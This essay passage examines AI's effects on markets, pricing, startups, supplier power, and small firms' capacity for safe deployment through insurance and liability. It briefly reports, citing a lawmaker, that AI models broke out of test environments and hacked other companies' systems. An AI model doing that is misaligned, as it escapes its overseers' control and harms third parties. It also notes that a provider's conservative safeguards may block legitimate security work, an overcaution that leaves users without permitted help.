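Firms can also use AI to set prices, which may raise markups without changing anyone's market share. Suppose a hotel room costs $50 a night to provide. Ten guests would pay up to $150 for it, and ten others up to $100. A single price of $100 fills 20 rooms and earns a profit of $1,000. If the hotel can use AI to tell the guests apart and charge each one the most they would pay, its profit rises to $1,500 with the same 20 guests.

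In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for American job postings that mention pricing and ask for AI skills. Their share of all pricing jobs rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 1.34 percent in early 2024, and larger firms were more likely to post them. The researchers then compared listed firms by how much this share had grown at each firm between 2010 and 2023. The table shows what was associated with an extra percentage point of growth.

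| Firms by number of workers in 2010 | Sales | Markups |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | +0.4% (not significant) | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Middle third | +1.7% | +1.2% |
| Largest third | +3.2% | −0.2% (not significant) |

Sales growth rose steadily with firm size, but only medium-sized firms had higher markups. Firooz and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI pricing raises markups especially at large firms, but these figures don't support that claim. Large firms may have used better pricing to sell more, or the simple measure of markups may work badly for them. Firms that build pricing systems may also have better products, so the pricing itself may not have caused any of these differences.

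The study misses firms that buy pricing software from a vendor, and Adams and colleagues point out that this matters most for small firms, which can't afford to build their own. They give the example of RealPage, whose centralized algorithm sets apartment rents across American cities. If many small landlords use the same tool, their rents could rise together without any of them gaining market share, and a concentration index would not show it.

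### Closures in China

Firooz and colleagues' model assumes a fixed number of firms outside the AI industry, so it can't show whether AI drives small firms out of business or helps new ones start. *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) examines both questions in China, using registration records that cover even the smallest firms.

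In 2013 China relaxed its restrictions on foreign computing companies. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and IBM entered the market, and the price of renting computing power fell sharply. Lu and colleagues compared how industries changed afterwards, depending on how much they relied on cloud computing and on AI. In industries that relied heavily on cloud computing, more firms opened, more closed, and concentration fell. Concentration rose in industries that relied heavily on AI. AI had no effect on how many firms opened, but it made medium and large firms less likely to close and small firms more likely to close.

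This is the strongest evidence here that AI can harm small firms that compete with large ones. But the sales records end in 2016, and the finding depends on one event that affected both technologies. Another change in China's AI-heavy industries around 2013 could have had the same effect.

Lu and colleagues' explanation for the contrast may lead to a different prediction today. Cloud computing spared firms the fixed cost of buying computers, while AI at the time still required them to collect data and hire specialists, both of which cost large firms less per unit. A modern AI subscription is closer to what cloud computing was then, so it might lower concentration where firms need only the subscription and raise it where they also need their own data and specialists.

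### Startups built around AI

New firms could reduce concentration if AI lets them compete with fewer workers. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared startups built around AI with others founded at about the same time in the same industries. The AI startups had 25 percent fewer workers but comparable valuations. They had proportionally more engineers and fewer managers and entry-level workers. According to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the 25 percent figure comes from nearly 2,900 startups backed by the investment program Y Combinator, and the difference was 12 percent among a much broader group of venture-backed firms.

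A valuation reflects what investors expect a firm to become, and investors may have paid extra for any firm with AI in its description. Kim and Koning also conclude that these startups stay small mainly because they build AI into what they sell, and less because they use AI tools in their existing work. Their finding therefore doesn't imply that an accounting firm could cut a quarter of its staff by subscribing to a chatbot.

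*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 94,789 American startups founded before ChatGPT came out. It gave each startup a score, the estimated share of its work that generative AI could do, and compared startups with high and low scores. If AI could do all of a startup's work, its employment fell by 8 percent relative to a startup where AI could do none. The average score was 31 percent, which implies a fall of about 2.5 percent, or a quarter of a job at a typical startup of 11 people. Startups with higher scores were also more likely to reach the top quarter of firms by sales.

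The number of startups also rose by 6 percent in the industries and states most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. Venture capital firms focused on those markets made 7 percent more investments, with initial funding 12 percent smaller on average. In the Chinese result, by contrast, AI had no effect on the number of new firms, perhaps because founders in 2023 could rent AI systems that they would have had to build in 2013.

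So far, this entry is too small to change concentration much. The startups in the study had average sales of about $700,000 a year. Sixty of them would sell $42 million a year in total, or 0.04 percent of sales in a $100 billion industry. New firms will reduce concentration only if some grow very large, and a startup that grows large enough can become the dominant firm.

### What AI suppliers keep

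Suppliers might capture most of the gains from AI, leaving little for large or small users, mainly because few companies sell the computing power that AI needs. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29 percent, Microsoft's at 20 percent and Google's at 13 percent. These three companies alone add 1,410 points to the market's concentration index.

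Suppliers in a concentrated market can charge high prices, but concentration alone doesn't show how much of the gain from AI they keep. The model of Firooz and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it assumes that AI producers charge 50 percent more than their costs and that new producers enter until that margin only just covers the cost of entry. If entry is harder in reality, suppliers could keep more of the gain, and AI might stay too expensive for the small adopters whose arrival is supposed to reduce concentration.

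The limited evidence suggests that companies using AI have kept a good part of the gain. Babina and colleagues found that the market value of companies outside the technology sector rose by about 22 percent more where AI investment was one standard deviation higher. Investors evidently did not expect suppliers to take all of the gain. However, those companies were hiring specialists to build their own AI, so they were less exposed to suppliers' prices than a firm that rents all of its AI today.

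The JPMorganChase records suggested that small businesses renting their AI paid very little of the extra revenue to suppliers. Suppliers could raise prices later, especially once a firm has connected an AI system to its records and switching would be costly. Researchers could test this better by following the same firms through a price increase and recording whether they pay it, switch suppliers or stop using AI.

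## Who can afford safe deployment: incidents, liability and insurance

A firm that uses AI may keep the gains while its clients or strangers bear the losses from its mistakes. Large firms take more precautions than small ones, but they also use AI on a far larger scale, so small firms don't necessarily do more harm in total. Small firms have a weaker financial reason to spend on safety, because a firm can't lose more than it owns and small firms own less.

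Safe deployment means testing an AI system before relying on it, limiting what it can access, monitoring what it does, having a person who can step in, and planning for failure. Suppose the 12-person accounting firm lets an AI agent send routine letters to clients. The firm could first try the agent on old letters, give it access to one client's folder at a time, and keep a log of what it sends. It could also make one partner responsible for switching the agent off, and decide in advance what to do if a client receives somebody else's tax return. These steps don't require expensive equipment, but they take staff time, much of it before the agent starts saving time.

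### Precautions and breaches by firm size

Hospital surveys record who tests AI, but the closest official evidence for businesses in general is about computer security. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025.

| | 1–9 workers | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff in security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
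| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Have a continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |
| Reviewed the risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Use an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Were victims of cyber crime in the past year | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

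Large businesses take more precautions but also report more breaches, partly because they are more likely to notice them. Ninety-one percent of them monitor their systems or users in some way, compared with 48 percent of all businesses. They also have more people to attack, and most of the attacks were phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to staff. A firm of 250 has 50 times as many inboxes as a firm of five, but the largest firms were only about 1.6 times as likely as the smallest to report a breach. That comparison makes large firms look safer than they are, because it counts a firm with a hundred breaches the same as a firm with one.

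The 69 percent breach rate for large businesses is based on only 155 respondents, so the true rate could easily be 7 percentage points higher or lower. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) put the rate at 74 percent a year earlier, and the fall since then may be sampling error.

The median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach was zero. The most expensive 5 percent cost at least £4,000 at firms with fewer than 50 workers and at least £10,000 at larger ones. At those minimums, a breach costs £800 per worker at a firm of five and £40 per worker at a firm of 250. These figures come from a survey too small to measure rare disasters well, and firms estimated their own costs, not their customers' losses.

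Evidence on recovery is more limited. Seventy-six percent of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21 percent of the smallest, but these figures don't measure how fast firms recover. One large transport company told interviewers that it had invested in faster recovery instead of buying insurance.

In the same survey, among businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24 percent had security practices for managing its risks, and 31 percent had no plans to introduce any. The 24 percent somewhat understates how prepared AI users are, because firms only considering AI have nothing to secure yet. About 21 percent of all businesses had adopted AI, and another 10 percent were adopting or considering it. Even if every firm with such practices had already adopted AI, these firms would make up only about 35 percent of adopters. The published figures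 don't break this result down by business size, so they don't show whether small AI users are less prepared than large ones.

### Less capacity does not mean more total harm

Allen's employment figures and Willison's adoption rates imply that roughly 23 percent of American workers are at AI-using firms with 250 or more workers, and 6 percent at those with fewer than 50. The small firms would have to cause nearly four times as much harm per worker to match the large firms' total harm.

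A firm can also make more errors in total while posing less risk to each client. Suppose the large accounting firm gets one letter in 200 wrong and the small firm gets one in 20. The large firm then sends 1,500 bad letters out of 300,000, and the small firm sends 15 out of 300. A letter from the large firm is a tenth as likely to be bad, but a regulator who wants to prevent as many bad letters as possible should start with that firm.

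Having plenty of safety staff doesn't prevent serious incidents. Few organizations know more about testing AI than AI companies, but Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that these companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems.

### The judgment-proof problem

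A firm is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay everything a court might order it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzed how this affects the care people take to avoid accidents.

Suppose a firm has $200,000 in assets and uses AI in a way that has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $2 million in harm. The expected harm is $40,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $10,000 a year would halve the risk, preventing $20,000 of expected harm a year. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) calls such a safeguard cost-justified because it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

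But the firm can lose only its $200,000. Its expected loss is $4,000 a year without the safeguard and $2,000 with it, so it would be paying $10,000 to save $2,000. The other $18,000 of benefit goes to the people the firm might harm. Because the safeguard cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, it saves a firm 1 percent of what that firm could lose. A firm therefore needs at least $1 million in assets to recover the safeguard's cost.

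Shavell (2005) adds that people with too few assets will also engage in risky activities too often. If the AI in this example brings in $15,000 a year, the firm gains $11,000 after its own expected losses and will go ahead. But the project loses $25,000 a year when everyone's losses are counted, and would still lose $15,000 with the safeguard, so the firm shouldn't run it at all. The model describes individuals, but Shavell expects many of the conclusions to hold for firms.

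Large firms can be judgment-proof too, although small firms become so at lower levels of damage. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $20 billion in damage, and it may be able to put a risky project into a subsidiary that owns very little.

Some owners could lose more than the firm's assets. An accountant who could lose a license and 20 years of income might value the firm at well over $1 million and buy the safeguard. Many owners would also take care because they don't want to hurt anyone.

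The British figures can't show how much the judgment-proof problem matters, because fixed costs would produce the same pattern. If fixed costs are the reason, small firms may be right to do less. If the firm uses AI so rarely that its yearly risk is 0.2 percent, the $10,000 safeguard prevents only $2,000 of expected harm and isn't worth buying, whoever bears the loss. A regulator would want to know which explanation applies before requiring every firm to buy the safeguard.

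### How insurance could correct it

Suppose an insurer covers the full $2 million and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If the insurer can see whether the firm has the safeguard, it will charge $40,000 a year without the safeguard and $20,000 with it. The firm now saves $20,000 a year in premiums by spending $10,000 on the safeguard.

| Firm's expected yearly cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
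|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can see the safeguard | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Full insurance, but the insurer can't see it | $40,000 | $50,000 |

In the last row, insurance removes even the $2,000 incentive the firm had to be careful, because the premium is the same whether or not it is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same general conclusion that requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

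The table also shows why firms might not buy this insurance voluntarily. An uninsured firm expects to lose $4,000 a year, so it has little financial reason to pay a $20,000 premium. A client or the law has to require it. But a legal requirement could shut out firms that should stay in business. If the law required $2 million in assets instead of insurance, it would exclude the firm with $200,000 even if its AI brought in $100,000 a year, far more than the expected harm.

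Cyber insurance gives some evidence that insurers can reward care. In the UK government survey, a charity said that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials, a government-endorsed certificate for basic technical controls. Between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 surveys, the share of businesses with the certificate rose from 5 to 12 percent among those with 10 to 49 workers and from 21 to 35 percent among large ones. Some businesses wanted it because clients had asked for it, so insurance was not the only reason for the rise. Old systems can also prevent certification. A large manufacturer said that the software running its machines would not comply.

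AI may be harder to insure in this way, because it is harder for an insurer to check whether a partner reads every AI-written letter before signing it than to confirm that a firm has a firewall.

### What insurers exclude and still cover

American insurers have begun excluding AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability insurance in January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. This insurance is the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. One version of the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel (Carrier Management, 2026).

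Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusion. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that more of them were asking state regulators for permission to use it, but that nobody would know how many had adopted it until customers renewed their policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told the magazine she expected rapid adoption in most kinds of insurance. Her firm advises businesses on such disputes, so it has some interest in businesses being worried. The firm also warns that some insurers have gone further, with "absolute" exclusions that remove cover whenever AI is involved.

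The standard exclusion might not matter much to the accounting firm, because bad tax advice rarely injures anyone physically and a firm would normally claim for it on a professional liability policy. The exclusion would matter more if the firm used AI to write an advertisement that libeled a competitor. It would matter a great deal to a small manufacturer if a customer lost a finger because of its AI-written instructions.

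Other policies may still pay for AI losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance could cover business lost when an AI-run logistics platform fails, and that policies protecting directors could cover claims that a company overstated what its AI could do. A large firm is more likely than a small one to hold several such policies and to have someone who checks what they cover.

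In the British survey, 40 percent of firms with 10 to 49 workers had cyber cover as part of a wider policy, and 15 percent had a separate cyber policy. Among large firms, 22 percent had cover within a wider policy and 32 percent had a separate one. If insurers add AI exclusions mainly to general policies, small firms could lose more of their cover than large ones, and some won't notice. Twenty-two percent of businesses in the survey didn't know whether they had any cyber insurance, even though the respondent was the person most responsible for security.

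The gap may be temporary. Fenwick compares AI with cyber risk. General policies once covered cyber risk without mentioning it, but insurers then excluded it and later sold separate cyber policies. If AI follows the same path, small firms will eventually be able to buy cover, but they may not know it exists. Among British businesses without cyber insurance, 39 percent did not know about it, while 19 percent said it was too expensive.

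### Who got the strongest defensive model

AI can also help firms defend themselves, but access has been unequal. In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Because attackers could use the same ability, it gave the model only to selected organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners besides Anthropic, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

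Nearly all 11 partners are very large companies, but small firms also benefit because Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool that many other programs use. It also found a way to take complete control of a machine running Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Developers have fixed all of these flaws. A three-person company with a Linux server gets the Linux fix without paying for the model.

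A small firm still has to install the update. Only 34 percent of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, compared with 73 percent of large ones. According to Anthropic, the software industry usually waits about 45 days after a fix is available before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to update. A firm that still hasn't updated by then is exposed to attackers who read those details. Repairs to shared software also don't fix flaws in a program that a small firm wrote for itself.

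Price was not the main barrier to using the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, with later use priced at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At that price, reading 10 million tokens of code and writing 1 million would cost $375. A thorough search would take many such passes, but a small software company could afford a few if it were given access.

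Access then widened. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organizations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* lists power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers among the new invitees. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations had spent two months lobbying for access. Lobbying is easier for an organization with a government affairs team. OpenAI also vets the security researchers and organizations that get its strongest tools for defense.

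In August, Anthropic put a successor model, Claude Mythos 5, into a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users receive the suggested repair but can't ask the model for an attack. At first, only customers on the company's Enterprise plan could use the product, though Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into tools those companies already sell.

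Since October, verified security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. According to Anthropic, they can apply from any paid plan, including individual plans, and everyday secure programming requires no special access. The 12-person accounting firm has no security professional who could apply, but its outside security provider might have one.

Large organizations therefore had a head start of several months. Nobody has shown whether this led to more breaches at small firms. The British survey finished in December 2025, before the model came out, so the next edition will be the first chance to check. Releasing the model to everyone in April might have been worse for small firms, since attackers would have had it too and small firms are slower to install security patches.

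### Safeguards that providers build in

The cheapest way to protect many small firms may be for the provider to build the safeguard once. Suppose 1,000 firms like the one with $200,000 in assets use the same AI system. If each has to buy its own safeguard for $10,000, none will, because each would save only $2,000. If the provider can build it for all of them for $1 million, it can charge each firm $1,000, which is less than the firm would save. If all 1,000 firms bought it, they would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year.

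In broad terms, Anthropic's code scanner comes with built-in limits on what its model can do. A person still has to approve every repair before the customer can use it, so the customer needs someone who can tell a good repair from a bad one.

The main objection is that a provider has to set limits without knowing each customer's situation. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company had been deliberately conservative when it released Claude Fable 5, a widely available model, and that the model's safeguards might block some legitimate security work. A large company can apply for an exception and explain why it needs one, while a small firm may conclude that the product doesn't work.

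### Shared services

Small firms already share security staff by hiring the same outside providers. In the British survey, firms with 10 to 249 workers were more likely than large firms to use one, and the share of the smallest firms using one rose from 39 to 44 percent in a year. Some interviewees valued having somebody on watch outside working hours. A medium-sized construction company said its provider searched for vulnerabilities and fixed them.

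The survey shows that firms hire providers, which is good evidence that small firms can buy part of what they need for safe deployment as a service. A provider could test an AI agent for a hundred accounting firms in much the same way. But the survey doesn't show that firms that hire providers suffer less harm.

Relying on a provider also creates a risk, because one provider's mistake may harm all its clients at once. Only 12 percent of the smallest businesses and 22 percent of those with 10 to 49 workers had reviewed the risks from their direct suppliers, so most would struggle to notice a bad provider.

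### Public support

Governments can pay part of the cost. In the invented example, a subsidy of a little over $8,000 would persuade the firm to buy the $10,000 safeguard. Taxpayers would spend about $8 million on 1,000 such firms and prevent $20 million of expected harm. But the government would also pay firms that would have bought the safeguard anyway. If half of the applicants were such firms, with more than $1 million in assets, half of the subsidy would change nothing.

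Free guidance helps only the firms that know about it. Only 17 percent of British businesses recognized the name Cyber Essentials when interviewers mentioned it. When asked where they got advice, 1 percent named the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's security agency, while 27 percent named outside consultants or providers. Governments might reach more small firms by training those consultants than by publishing another guide.

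Public bodies can also need help with security, since a small town may have no more security staff than a small company. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered American state, local and tribal governments up to $15 million in free usage to find and fix security flaws. But free usage is also a way for a supplier to win customers, and a town will have to pay to keep using the service once the credits run out.

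### Making developers liable

Lawmakers could instead make AI developers pay for the harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, that would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another proposal, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

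Suppose the provider's safeguard costs $5 million instead of $1 million. The 1,000 firms would pay at most $2,000 each, or $2 million in total, so the provider can't recover the cost by selling it to them. But if the provider is liable for the harm, the safeguard saves it $20 million a year, so the provider gains by building it. Victims are also more likely to be paid, because the provider has more money than the firm.

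The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants AI developers to be liable even when nobody can prove they were careless. It argues that developers now use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies. If so, liability often falls on the companies least able to pay. Small firms have little power to change a standard contract, while a bank with 100,000 employees can negotiate.

The usual objection is that liability would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good reply if courts can tell who caused the harm. If the accounting firm gives an agent access to every client's records and the agent sends them to the wrong people, the firm made the model's mistake possible. If the developer had to pay for everything, the firm would lose even its $2,000 incentive to limit access. Careful customers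 would also face higher prices, unless the developer could charge careless ones more.

Developers, too, could be unable to pay the damages if a powerful model caused a catastrophe. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that the leading AI companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. The companies understand one another's technology better than an ordinary insurer could, so they should be better at judging whether a developer has taken enough care. They are also competitors, and might set standards that a new company would struggle to meet.

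None of this will help small firms soon, because the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.
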